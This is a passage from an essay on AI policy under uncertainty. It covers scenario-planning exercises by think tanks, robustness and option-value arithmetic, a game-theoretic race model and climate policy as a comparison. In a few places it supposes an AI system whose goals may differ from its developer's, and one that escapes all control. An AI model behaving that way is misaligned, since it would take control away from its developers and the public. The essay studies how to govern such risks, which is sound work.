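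### What the exercises recommended

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, has the most explicit method. Evaluators for its *AI Preparedness* worked with five futures. In Plateau, progress slows as data run short and AI agents stay unreliable. In Big AI, a few firms dominate. In Arms Race, the United States and China put competition ahead of safety. In Diplomacy, a serious AI incident or credible evidence of catastrophic risk leads governments to negotiate. In Takeoff, AI systems fully automate their own research and development.

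The evaluators began with more than forty proposals for Europe. They judged each for urgency, political tractability, difficulty and performance across the five futures, stated their confidence in recommending it, and voted for a personal top ten. CFG kept twenty proposals that did well across the futures, giving extra weight to confidence and votes. It flagged any option for which three or more evaluators saw a significant downside in at least one future.

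CFG considers six of the twenty very urgent: a unified capital market, government AI experts paid close to industry salaries, zones with fast permits for data centers, AI-powered cyber defense, research on making models harder to misuse, and basic safety science. The others include plans for tax revenue if AI displaces workers and a "CERN for AI", a jointly governed institution with enough computing power to train frontier models.

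Some of these proposals would be expensive and difficult to carry out. CFG rates the capital market reform low on political tractability and high on difficulty, because it means harmonizing insolvency law and financial supervision across 27 countries. But none of the twenty proposals would limit how far or how fast anyone develops AI. Pauses in development do come up in the Diplomacy future as something governments might negotiate, but they are part of the scenario's background rather than a move Europe could work towards.

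CFG is also lenient in grading the six competitiveness proposals. Its notes on robustness rate them from "critical" in some futures to "moderate value" or "less urgent" in others, and mention no future in which a proposal does harm. More European computing power could conceivably add to a race, for instance, but CFG rates data center zones as critical in both Arms Race and Takeoff.

The list in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) came out of a conversation, and the federation reports no scoring. About 80 people from government, industry, universities and civil society met in the US Capitol in September 2025. They discussed how artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches skilled people at most mental work) might emerge, and what "no-regrets" actions the government could take to prepare. The federation drew six policy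 options from the discussion:

1. definitions of advanced AI based on what it can do, with signposts that show when it is getting close;
2. government capacity to test AI systems independently;
3. war games and contingency plans;
4. trusted channels through which AI companies can report incidents and emerging risks;
5. a coordination hub modeled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center;
6. closer coordination with allies.

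Participants were also skeptical of a "Manhattan Project for AI", a centralized state effort to build AGI. They preferred preparing for a range of contingencies to "attempting to control development outright". So they disfavored drastic steps to speed up AI development as well as drastic steps to control it.

Mazarr and Agachi (2025) wrote *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, one of several strategies for the United States that RAND has published. They surveyed existing AI strategy documents, set out six archetypal strategies, and finished with several no-regret steps that could serve as the foundations of a comprehensive strategy. Because the archetypes are strategies rather than futures, a step that suits all six may still do badly in a future that none of them allows for. Mazarr and Agachi also start from the productivity, growth and national power that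 a country could gain by applying AI widely, which doesn't naturally lead to considering a halt.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, are closer in spirit to robust planning. They worry about an all-out race in which each state expects that whoever reaches AGI first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. To avoid strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, and to keep as many long-term options as possible, they want the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop counters to its adversaries' AI-enabled forces. They draw on what stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

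Rideout is defined as a strategy neither for winning the race nor for restricting the pace of progress, so it excludes both the sprint and the brake. Keeping up with fast-changing military technology could still be expensive in every future, and if it were, Rideout would be the closest these exercises come to a robust drastic move. But it may not avert disaster in every future, because it mainly addresses conflict between states, and it is less clear what this kind of resilience would do about an AI system that nobody can control.

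In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compare three drastic options for governing AI with military uses: a non-proliferation club like the one for nuclear weapons, verified limits on what even great powers may develop, and an international body with a monopoly on the most advanced AI. They conclude that it is too soon to tell which is most feasible, and look for steps that would bring a high return under all three.

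Some of these steps are political. Researchers could study how existing institutions might serve such a regime, and how a deal between two countries or among a small group might grow. American and Soviet talks, for example, eventually led to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which now has 190 signatories. Other steps are technical, such as building tracking hardware into advanced chips, adopting know-your-customer rules for chip sellers, and researching verification. These would make it harder to break out of an agreement and would allow later inspections to be less intrusive.

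### Sorting the recommendations

The table sorts the items in three of these lists by the four tests, using each list's own description of what an item would do. It counts the proposals of Emery-Xu and colleagues as five items.

| List | No-regret | Option | Big bet | Robust and drastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFG | 15 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Federation of American Scientists | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

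CFG's four options are the data center zones (which it says "create optionality without over-commitment"), a high-security data center, the tax plans, and tools for verifying international agreements. The CERN for AI is the bet, because one more frontier developer could make a dangerous race worse. The federation's single option is contingency planning.

Other people would sort some items differently. Reducing Europe's dependence on others for energy, materials and security might belong in the last column, because it would probably cost a lot in any future. But even then the column would hold only one of the 31 items, and it wouldn't restrain AI.

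The critics are right that the column is empty but slightly wrong about why. These planners recommend some expensive and politically painful steps, as long as the steps would be worthwhile even if AI turns out to be tame, and they avoid steps they would regret in that case. A third of the items are options, which can lead to drastic action later. Three lists are a small sample, and their compilers were looking for steps that are useful in every case.

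### Method, menu or client

Much of the explanation is in that search. The federation's participants discussed no-regrets actions, so a robust drastic move could not have qualified. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, spell out a similar screen. They were responding to an open letter in which employees of AI companies asked governments to "pace" frontier development. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, so they set five conditions for anything done now. A measure should:

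1. target only development activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely;
4. avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage;
5. avoid creating a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse.

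Twenty-three measures pass the screen, from a larger budget for the government's AI testing center to a consortium for verification technology. A halt fails the screen's third condition, however much good it might do in the dangerous scenario. The screen is a sensible way to find measures that people who disagree about AI could all take now. But as a test of robustness it is one-sided, like Narayanan and Kapoor's "not harmful" standard, because it doesn't count the regret of having done too little.

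CFG's test is looser, since a proposal can perform well in all five futures even if it requires large sacrifices in some of them. The options CFG considered and the audience it wrote for therefore probably matter more. CFG says that it prioritized robust, tractable measures over those that are politically challenging or highly specific to one scenario. It also wrote for the European Commission and the EU's member states, which can't halt AI development in California or Shenzhen. Europe could campaign for an international halt, but no European institution could impose one. A strategist who advises only Washington faces much the same limit.

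*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND crisis exercises in which participants, led by a simulated National Security Advisor, discuss courses of action "presented by their staffs" and then recommend one to the president. Because the options are set before the discussion, whoever writes the staff papers strongly influences the recommendation. The scenarios themselves need not be biased in this way. For *AI Scenarios 2030*, the British Government Office for Science combined six critical uncertainties into five futures and deliberately left out any intervention by the UK government, so that officials could test policies against them. But no large policy can pass the test if officials try only small ones.

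Screening for political feasibility is especially awkward in scenario exercises. A planner who drops a proposal because today's parliaments would reject it assumes that politics stays the same in every future, and scenarios are supposed to expose such assumptions. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) warns that some ideas that seem infeasible today will look urgent and obvious in hindsight. In CFG's own Diplomacy future, for example, an AI incident makes governments willing to negotiate over pauses.

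Sponsors seem to have had less influence, at least in the one case that is easy to check. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, paid for the federation's roundtable, yet the six options do not include a pause.

The menu of options and the client can't fully explain such modest recommendations, though. Emery-Xu and colleagues considered three drastic regimes and had no government to please, yet for now they recommended only preparation. Looking for steps that suit every regime had the same effect as looking for steps that suit every future. Common ground can still include large undertakings. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) names two things that humanity needs before it can enjoy the benefits of AI: an ecosystem in which people keep meaningful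 agency alongside AI, and a global security architecture stable enough for somebody to build that ecosystem. The security architecture would be a huge undertaking, but it is easier to agree on while nobody has said what each country must give up.

Some scenario work recommends costly restraint. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Daniel Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, go further in *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Lawfare describes as a policy pathway to delaying superintelligence.

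*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from the AI Futures Project, describes a method called scenario scrutiny, which differs from robustness analysis. People with a proposal write one concrete, plausible story in which it makes the world better. Turner and Kokotajlo (2025) report trying this with a proposal that the United States and China agree to a pause before either had an AI system that could outdo the best human programmers. They noticed that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification technology, most of which did not exist, so they added a crash program to develop it earlier in the story. The exercise changed their current priorities.

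This method can lead planners to recommend drastic action because they start by assuming a dangerous future and look for what would work there. It does less to test the downsides of the same action if the danger never came, although Turner and Kokotajlo do encourage "what if" questions, such as what happens if timelines are longer than expected. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors a halt, has compared four scenarios for how governments might handle AI. But none of the planners whose lists are sorted above took a restraint with serious downsides, tested it in both benign and dangerous futures, and reported its regret in each. The record therefore supports the critics about what planners do, but it is much weaker evidence about robustness analysis, because most of these planners were applying a stricter test.

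### The case for resilience

Resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, appears in most of these exercises, and some researchers want it to be much more central to policy. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) place themselves between people who expect superintelligence to remake society and people who defend the status quo. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. They describe societal resilience as the most neglected defense against AI risks, and they also urge institutional reform.

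Resilience appeals to a robust planner because it helps in many scenarios. A hospital that can keep working without its computer network will cope better with an AI-driven cyberattack, an ordinary criminal attack or a power failure. A government can justify this kind of preparation without a forecast of AI progress, and it doesn't need a rival's consent.

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds an argument from competition. Jackson borrows from the sociologist Charles Perrow the idea that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts are tightly linked, and expects AI agents to make such accidents a normal part of life. A country's competitive position then depends on how much of AI's benefit is left after subtracting the damage, so the country that reaches advanced AI first may fall behind one that arrives later but handles accidents better. Jackson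 considers four hypothetical futures, all with large benefits from AI but with different kinds and amounts of harm, and argues that resilience becomes more important strategically as the harm gets worse and spreads more easily.

Those futures were designed to lie between radical abundance and cataclysm. They give good reason to think resilience is robust across the middle of the range, where a society that suffers an accident survives to recover from it, but they can't show that it is robust at the cataclysmic end. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on a RAND exercise with a more alarming premise, and its participants also wanted resilience. They prioritized rapid analysis of AI and cyber threats, tougher critical infrastructure, and a detailed response plan, all in place before the crisis. That is some evidence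 that resilience still helps when things go very wrong, but it doesn't show that resilience would be enough.

Defenders of resilience could answer that a future in which AI escapes all control is too speculative to guide policy. They may be right, but then their case depends on a judgment about which scenarios to include. Someone who includes that future can accept everything they say about hospitals and power grids and still want stronger measures.

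### Useful everywhere, sufficient nowhere

Courtney and colleagues noticed a version of this problem among executives who think that everything is uncertain. These executives tend to avoid critical decisions about products and markets and work on quality management or internal cost cutting instead. Courtney and colleagues call such programs valuable but "not substitutes for strategy". They are also wary of small hedging investments, because it is often hard to tell whether these reserve a company's right to play or "just reserve the right to lose".

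Turner and Kokotajlo make the same objection about AI, using legal liability for developers as their example. They imagine an American company in 2027 whose newest AI system speeds up its research fiftyfold. The company isn't sure that the system shares its goals, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. The company may lose control of the system if it continues, but it gives up its lead if it shuts the system down. Liability law might have prevented some risky product launches earlier, but it does not resolve this dilemma. Emery-Xu and colleagues make a similar point about mild international rules. Tying market access to safety standards, as governments do in civil aviation, could considerably reduce the risks of civilian AI, but it would not stop a race in military AI.

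No single measure has to do everything, and Turner and Kokotajlo accept that liability may well add value as part of a broader package. But then the package itself needs testing. CFG insists that its twenty proposals work as a system and that carrying out only some of them won't bring partial results, yet its evaluators scored the proposals one by one. Each measure can do better than carrying on in every future while all twenty together still end below the disaster line in one, much as cheap preparation in the invented table raises the worst score only from 0 to 10. Scoring the whole list against that line in each future would take little extra work and would show whether the package is enough.

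Options are easier to defend, because their purpose is to make a larger step possible. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness*, which introduces its research on what to plan for now, reports a common finding that people must develop the tools for a crisis long before it arrives. But an option protects people only if someone uses it, and these lists are vague about when that should happen. The federation wants signposts that show when AI is approaching a dangerous level, but attaches no particular action to passing one. Fist and colleagues are more specific. They want a government agency to set thresholds of unacceptable risk for automated AI research, and guidelines on how companies would shift researchers and computing power to safer work. However, a breach would only "trigger consideration of efforts" to make that shift, so a government could comply just by discussing it.

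## Irreversibility and the value of waiting

Many of the steps that AI planners recommend give them the option to act later. In the 1960s, operational researchers began judging whole plans by how well they keep options open, which they also called robustness. Critics of robust planning can base their strongest argument on this version of robustness, at least when they argue against irreversible actions.

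### Robustness as flexibility

Gupta and Rosenhead's *Robustness in Sequential Investment Decisions* (1968) is about companies that expand through a series of linked investments over many years. The plan that looks best today may look poor in ten years, after the company has built its first factories. The paper therefore advises planners to choose early steps that keep as many good plans open as possible, and tests this advice on the choice of sites for new factories.

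Rosenhead (2013), in *Robustness Analysis*, gives the formula. Let *S* be the set of all end states that are acceptable at the planning horizon, and *S*ᵢ the ones that planners can still reach after making the first commitment *d*ᵢ. Then

Robustness(*d*ᵢ) = number of end states in *S*ᵢ ÷ number of end states in *S*.

Suppose planners would accept any of five arrangements for advanced AI in twenty years: everyone can run it, a few licensed companies run it, one international laboratory runs it, only narrow systems for uses like medicine exist, or there is no advanced AI at all. If a company publishes the weights of its most capable model, only the first arrangement remains reachable, so publication scores 1/5. A ban on general-purpose AI that nobody could repeal leaves the last two, so it scores 2/5. A one-year pause leaves all five reachable, so it scores 1.

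A first move that planners can completely undo scores 1, the maximum, because they can still reach every end state they could have reached before. An irreversible move can at best tie, and it scores lower if it rules out even one acceptable end state, however good the others are. The charge against robust planning is therefore largely true here, and it follows from the arithmetic alone.

But the formula doesn't include cost. A one-year pause might be enormously expensive and still get the highest possible score, so the measure is biased against permanent actions, but not against all harsh ones.

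Robustness analysis isn't always biased towards inaction. Dyson and Oliveira (2007), in *Flexibility, Robustness and Real Options*, consider a company that wants to enter the British electricity market. It can buy a gas plant, buy a coal plant or hold off, and it chooses again two years later. If gas and electricity are both expensive, five of the six possible end states are good enough. Buying coal first leaves three of those five within reach, while holding off leaves only two. Holding off is also the only first move that could leave the company with no plant when electricity prices are high. Buying gas first also leaves three good end states within reach if both prices are high, but it leaves none if gas is expensive and electricity is cheap. Coal is therefore the most robust first move.

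Dyson and Oliveira analyzed the same decision in two other ways. A decision tree with the company's own probabilities recommended waiting two years for a government policy paper. A "real options" valuation, which applies the mathematics of financial options to physical investments, took its probabilities from a share price and recommended buying the gas plant immediately. The robustness count gave a third answer, so only the decision tree recommended delay. They wrote that robustness might lead to safer choices "but not to the extent of doing nothing".

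Doing nothing can also close off end states when others are acting. If a competitor will publish its weights next year unless governments intervene, doing nothing leaves only one of the five AI arrangements open, so planners should score it at 1/5 as well.

The count is also flawed because it gives a barely acceptable end state as much weight as a wonderful one and leaves out how much planners will know when they make their next choice.

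### What waiting is worth

In 1974, economists found a way to measure the value of keeping options open. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs can reduce its net benefits, and that an efficient policy will then generally restrict the activity. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests, and showed that planners who replace each uncertain quantity with its average will make irreversible choices too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

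Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the reasoning in its simplest form. The owner of some land can develop it now or preserve it. Developed land stays developed, but an owner who preserves it can choose again in the next period. Write *B*(preserve, θ) and *B*(develop, θ) for the benefits in that later period, where θ stands for facts that the owner doesn't know yet. The option value is

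E[max{*B*(preserve, θ), *B*(develop, θ)}] − max{E[*B*(preserve, θ)], E[*B*(develop, θ)]},

where E means the average over what θ might turn out to be. The term on the left is what the owner can expect by learning θ and then choosing. The term on the right is what the owner can expect by choosing now, on the averages. The difference is never negative, because people who choose after seeing the facts can always make the choice they would have made without them.

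Fisher also shows that this is equivalent to the option value in the theory of business investment, and stresses that delay has value only if the owner learns something by waiting. A positive option value doesn't prove that waiting is right, because waiting also has drawbacks.

Suppose that a company can build a powerful AI system. The result is worth 100 if the system is safe and −300 if it isn't, and the chance that it is safe is 80 percent. Never building it is worth 0. Building now is worth on average

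0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20.

The company could instead wait for a year, at a cost of 10. If research during that year reveals the truth, it will build only a safe system, which gives 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70. If the research reveals nothing, the company faces the same gamble as before and is 10 worse off, which gives 10. When the chance of learning the truth is *q*, waiting is therefore worth

70*q* + 10(1 − *q*) = 10 + 60*q*.

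This exceeds 20 only if *q* is greater than one in six. The 60 is Fisher's option value, the difference between the 80 the company can expect if it knows the truth before choosing and the 20 it can expect if it doesn't. Waiting is better when *q* times 60 is greater than the 10 lost by waiting.

Waiting can be worthwhile even if research doesn't settle the question completely, which it rarely does. By the same arithmetic, a safety test that every safe system passes is worth a year's delay if it catches more than one unsafe system in six. False alarms make the test much less useful. If it also fails one safe system in ten, it has to catch more than 30 percent of the unsafe ones to justify the delay.

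Whether a delay is worthwhile also depends on how confident the company already is that the system is safe. If it is 90 percent confident, the delay needs at least a one-in-three chance of revealing the truth. If it is 97 percent confident, the delay isn't worthwhile even if it is certain to reveal the truth. People who disagree about a pause may therefore disagree about the danger, about how much a year of research would reveal, or both.

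### Irreversibility on both sides

Policies can be hard to undo, just as building can. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, points out that if a government makes coal-burning power stations install scrubbers, no later government can get that money back. This is a reason to wait for better evidence before regulating. But greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, and some damaged ecosystems never recover, which is a reason to regulate before the evidence is complete. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out both considerations, so it overstates the case for early regulation by ignoring the sunk cost of scrubbers and understates it by ignoring the permanence of the damage.

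These effects can be large. In one of Pindyck's examples, a government that knew the future harm from a pollutant should act once each ton does $16 of damage a year. With moderate uncertainty about how that harm will change, it should wait until the damage reaches $32 per ton a year.

*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck 2001) gives an example in which waiting is only slightly better than acting now. A policy costing $2 billion would permanently end emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton in the environment now does $20 of harm a year, and in ten years this will change to either $10 or $30, with equal chances. A conventional analysis puts the benefits of acting now at $2.5 billion, which exceeds the cost, so it recommends acting. But the government could also wait ten years and adopt the policy only if the harm turns out to be high. Waiting would save an expected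 $1.330 billion, while acting now would prevent $1.243 billion in expected damage, so waiting is better by $87 million.

Pindyck then halves the rate at which the pollutant disappears, from 2 percent a year to 1 percent, so the damage lasts longer. Everything else, including the cost of the policy, stays the same. The damage that early action prevents rises to $1.492 billion, and acting now comes out ahead by $162 million.

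Surprisingly, greater uncertainty can favor waiting even when it makes the bad case worse. Suppose that the future harm will be either $0 or $40 per ton, so the average is still $20. With the original decay rate, waiting is now better by $506 million, and it is still better if the pollutant disappears more slowly. The government will adopt the policy in year ten whether the harm is $30 or $40. But if the pollution proves harmless, the government would more strongly regret having already paid for the policy.

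This result conflicts with the view that more uncertainty always strengthens the case for precaution. But it holds only if the policy is still available in year ten and the damage done in the meantime is limited. Pollution builds up gradually in Pindyck's model, so a government that waits adds only ten years of extra pollution. With AI, the event that the policy was meant to prevent might happen during the wait.

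AI and its regulation can both be hard to reverse. Rules can be hard to repeal once an agency exists to enforce them and companies have reorganized around them, and repeal can't bring back patients who died while the rules delayed a new medicine. The technology can be hard to recall for the reasons that apply to published weights, and also because hospitals, armies and companies may come to depend on it. The irreversibility of either one therefore doesn't settle what to do now.

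### A window that may close

In a second example, both building and banning are permanent. The payoffs from building are the same as before, but the chance that the system is dangerous is now 40 percent. Building immediately is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 300 = −60. A permanent ban is worth 0, because it prevents the disaster but gives up the benefits forever. Governments could also wait a year, without reducing any of the payoffs, and be certain to learn whether the system is dangerous. They would then let companies build it if it is safe and ban it if it is dangerous, provided that a ban is still possible.

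They may not be able to. By then the necessary chips may be everywhere, the companies may be too powerful, or the politicians who favored a ban may have lost office. If the window for a ban has closed, somebody builds the system even though everyone knows it is dangerous. With a chance *c* that the window closes, waiting is worth

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × *c* × 300 = 60 − 120*c*.

This beats the ban only if *c* is below 50 percent. If waiting the year causes a loss of 10, as in the first example, *c* must be below about 42 percent.

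In this example, waiting is the risky choice, and a drastic, irreversible ban avoids that risk. A ban that governments could lift later would be better still, since they could impose it now and lift it if they learn the system is safe. The choice is hard only because the ban is permanent, so people who propose bans should say how one would end.

The limit depends heavily on how dangerous people think the system is:

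| Chance that the system is dangerous | Waiting beats a permanent ban if the chance of the window closing is below |
|---|---|
| 30% | 78% |
| 40% | 50% |
| 60% | 22% |
| 80% | 8% |

Like the thresholds for the invented payoff table, these limits can help people who reject precise probabilities. Suppose some governments agree only that the chance that AI will turn out to be dangerous is between 30 and 60 percent. They should all prefer to wait if they think the window has less than a 22 percent chance of closing within the year, and they should all prefer the ban if they think that chance is above 78 percent. Between those figures they will disagree, but they will know that it would help to find out more about how long a ban will remain possible, which may be easier to study than whether AI will be dangerous.

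Anyone who refuses to compare likelihoods even roughly cannot use this reasoning and needs another rule. Minimax regret, for example, favors the ban here whatever the probabilities, because the largest regret is 100 for the ban and 300 for waiting.

The payoffs can matter more than the probabilities. If we value the disaster at −3,000 instead of −300, waiting beats the ban only when the window has less than a 5 percent chance of closing. The value assigned to a catastrophe therefore largely determines the policy, and people who place enormous weight on extinction will almost never find waiting worth the risk. They should state that weight openly so that others can see how much of the conclusion depends on it.

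### Waiting to build and waiting to regulate

People use option value to argue for opposite policies on AI. Those who want to delay building AI say that humanity can build a system later but may be unable to get rid of one it has already built. Those who want to delay regulation argue similarly that governments can pass a law later but may be unable to repeal it.

In *The Value of Waiting*, a post for the think tank American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) argues for delaying AI regulation. Regulators hold a "regulatory real option", meaning they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know more. A new rule can be worth less than it seems because adopting it uses up some of that flexibility. Rinehart is responding to people who worry that technology moves faster than law and want governments to close the gap. Rinehart adds that AI would still be subject to law during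 a delay, since there are already more than 500 relevant regulations, standards and other governance documents at the US federal level, and agencies have powers over consumer protection and product recalls.

This argument is good when officials would otherwise write detailed rules for products that hardly anyone has used yet. They would probably learn a lot from watching how people use the products, and a mistake in the rules could last for years. Rinehart worries in particular about rushed state laws. He also admits that waiting has a downside, since companies that deploy AI experience the regulators' flexibility as legal uncertainty, and some ask for federal rules to escape it.

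The argument is much weaker for catastrophic risks. Rinehart writes that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention", but detecting a danger helps only if someone can still act on it. The recall powers he mentions wouldn't work on published weights. In the terms of the second example, he considers the harm of adopting a rule too early but says little about the chance that the window for adopting one closes.

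People who favor delaying the construction of advanced AI can make the opposite mistake. They emphasize that advanced AI may be permanent and sometimes pay less attention to what anyone would learn during the delay. Many researchers think they learn about AI systems mainly by building and testing them. If they are right, a year without building might reveal very little. In the first example, a delay isn't worthwhile if it has less than a one-in-six chance of revealing the truth. Anyone who proposes waiting should therefore say what research will happen during the wait and which result would end it.

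Governments that wait to regulate AI while companies release systems freely for several years will learn a good deal about fraud, bias and ordinary accidents. They may learn much less about systems far more capable than any in use, because a few quiet years with weaker systems are poor evidence about stronger ones.

Option value also counts more against some rules than others. Requirements to test models or report accidents are fairly easy to repeal, and they produce the information that Rinehart wants regulators to wait for, so his own reasoning seems to favor adopting them early.

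### When a rival won't wait

Both arguments assume that whoever waits will still have a choice afterwards. Economists who study competing investors have long known that this assumption can fail, because a company that waits may lose the market to a competitor. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that rivalry over AGI removes almost all the value of waiting, even when both sides know the technology could ruin them.

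The model has two identical players, which Tan compares to the United States and China. Neither is averse to risk. AGI is worth *V*, and the first player to deploy it pays a cost *I*. The system is safe with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it is safe, the follower gets a share *S* of the value and the leader gets the rest. If it is unsafe, each player loses *D*. The payoffs are

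Leader = (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower = *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

A player prefers to lead when the leader's payoff is higher. The ruin term, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels, and leading is better whenever

*V* > *I* ÷ [(1 − 2*S*)π].

The size of the catastrophe has disappeared from the decision. It still matters to whether deployment is worthwhile in itself, which requires the leader's payoff to be above zero:

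*V* > [*I* + (1 − π)*D*] ÷ [(1 − *S*)π].

Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where each player deploys even though it expects to lose by it. Suppose the chance of safety is 80 percent, the cost is 10, each player loses 300 if AGI proves unsafe, and the winner takes the whole prize. The players race as soon as AGI is worth more than 12.5, but the leader expects to gain from deploying only above 87.5. A planner who cared about both players would count the loss of 300 twice and wait until AGI was worth 162.5. If AGI is worth 50, the leader expects to lose 30 but deploys anyway, because a follower would expect to lose 60.

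A worse catastrophe widens this region. If the loss is 3,000, the players still race once AGI is worth more than 12.5, but deployment isn't worthwhile for the leader until AGI is worth 762.5. Tan therefore expects a "warning shot", a limited disaster that shows how dangerous AI is, to do little to slow a race unless it also leads governments to change the payoffs. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a country that holds back can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

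The problem gets worse if each player thinks its own safety work is better than its rival's. With the numbers above, a player that thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70 percent chance would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing, just to stop the rival from going first.

The algebra is right, but the result depends on what each player expects to happen if it holds back. Tan compares leading with following, and following means the other side deploys immediately, with the same chance of disaster. The model has no payoff for a world in which neither side deploys. Suppose we add one, worth 0, and let *r* be the chance that the rival deploys if this player doesn't. With AGI worth 50 and ruin at 300, deploying is worth −30 and holding back is worth −60*r*, so the player should hold back if *r* is below one half. If ruin costs 3,000, it should hold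 back unless it is more than 95 percent sure that the rival will deploy. The size of the catastrophe therefore matters again, and a larger one gives the player more reason to hold back, as most people would expect.

Tan acknowledges that the paper's model starts with the race underway and takes the rival's acceleration as given. A RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that their model describes players who have yet to decide whether to race. Whether Tan's assumption fits the United States and China depends on what their governments believe about each other, which a model of payoffs cannot establish.

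The value at which racing starts also depends on the assumption that the winner takes everything. If the follower kept 40 percent of the value, racing would start at 62.5 instead of 12.5, and neither player would deploy an AGI worth 50. The model doesn't calculate what waiting is worth over time. The value of AGI moves randomly in Tan's setup, but the thresholds come from comparing payoffs at a single moment, and Tan leaves it to future research to price the option to wait.

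Even with these limits, the model identifies a real problem for a country that considers waiting alone. If its rival is nearly certain to go ahead, it bears the losses from delay and avoids none of the danger. Tan therefore thinks that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work, since they don't change the payoffs. The paper's remedies go much further. One is to make any developer post collateral that it forfeits if it deploys without independent safety certification. To align private incentives with the interests of both players, the penalty would have to be twice the loss that each would suffer, and Tan concedes that nobody could pay this if the loss is global ruin. Another is a treaty that shares the prize. With the numbers above, the follower would have to receive about 46 percent of it for the players to wait as long as the planner would.

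Reliable monitoring could also restore the value of waiting, because a country that knows its rival is years from deployment has time to be careful. But Tan warns that monitoring could also lead a country that sees it is about to lose to deploy an unsafe system first. Rivalry therefore weakens the case for waiting unilaterally and strengthens the case for a binding agreement that makes each side confident the other will wait too. Such an agreement would itself be a drastic step, but without one, waiting may do little to keep either side's options open.

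## Climate policy as a case where robustness favoured drastic action

Climate policy raises many of the same difficulties as AI policy. The damage can be permanent, preventing it is expensive, and each country would rather that others paid. Unlike AI policy, it has many published models that estimate both the damage and the cost of preventing it, so researchers can run a full robustness analysis and see whether it recommends drastic action.

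### A hundred models, used twice

Economists study climate policy with integrated assessment models, in which economic growth causes emissions, emissions cause warming, and warming reduces output. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Lisa Rennels and colleagues split such models into four parts and collected published versions of each: five projections of population, growth and emissions; two climate models; two accounts of what it costs to cut emissions; and five estimates of the economic damage from warming. Combining these in every possible way gives 100 complete models.

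For each of 100 models, they worked out the best path of emissions cuts up to 2300, assuming that model was correct. They then treated the models as possible futures, tested all 100 resulting policies in each one, and chose by minimax regret, which selects the policy whose largest regret in any future is smallest.

Under the robust policy, the world reaches net-zero carbon dioxide emissions in 2050 and then quickly starts removing more than it emits. About 80 percent of the candidate policies reach net zero only after 2050, and 30 percent only after 2100. Rennels and colleagues also calculated the policy that maximizes expected welfare if all 100 models are equally likely. It reaches net zero nearly thirty years later than the robust policy.

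Peak warming under the robust policy is between 1.8 and 2.6°C, depending on the future. Across all policies and futures, it ranges from 1.8 to 5°C. The average is 2.2°C under the robust policy and 2.6°C across all policies and futures, so the robust policy mainly protects against the hottest outcomes. Each of these figures is an average over many runs of one model, so actual warming could still be higher.

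This policy is drastic because it would replace most of the world's energy system in about 25 years, and nobody could get the money back if warming proved mild. But it is less abrupt than a halt. The calculation caps the fall in emissions at 2.2 billion tons of carbon dioxide a year, so no candidate policy ends emissions immediately.

### Lopsided regret

The analysis by Rennels and colleagues favoured a strict policy because emitting too much carbon causes more regret than emitting too little. They compared errors of about 500 billion tons of carbon in each direction, which is more than 40 years of emissions at recent rates. Emitting too much causes about four times as much regret on average, and the largest regret is about fifteen times as high.

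As a simplified example, suppose the ideal amount of emissions is somewhere between 0 and 1,000 units, and each unit too many causes 15 times as much regret as each unit too few. A planner who emits *x* units risks a regret of 15*x* if the ideal was 0, and of 1,000 − *x* if it was 1,000. The planner minimises the larger of these by making them equal, at *x* = 62.5. If mistakes in both directions were equally bad, the planner would choose 500. Lopsided regret therefore leads the planner to choose nearly the strictest policy, despite having no idea which amount is right.

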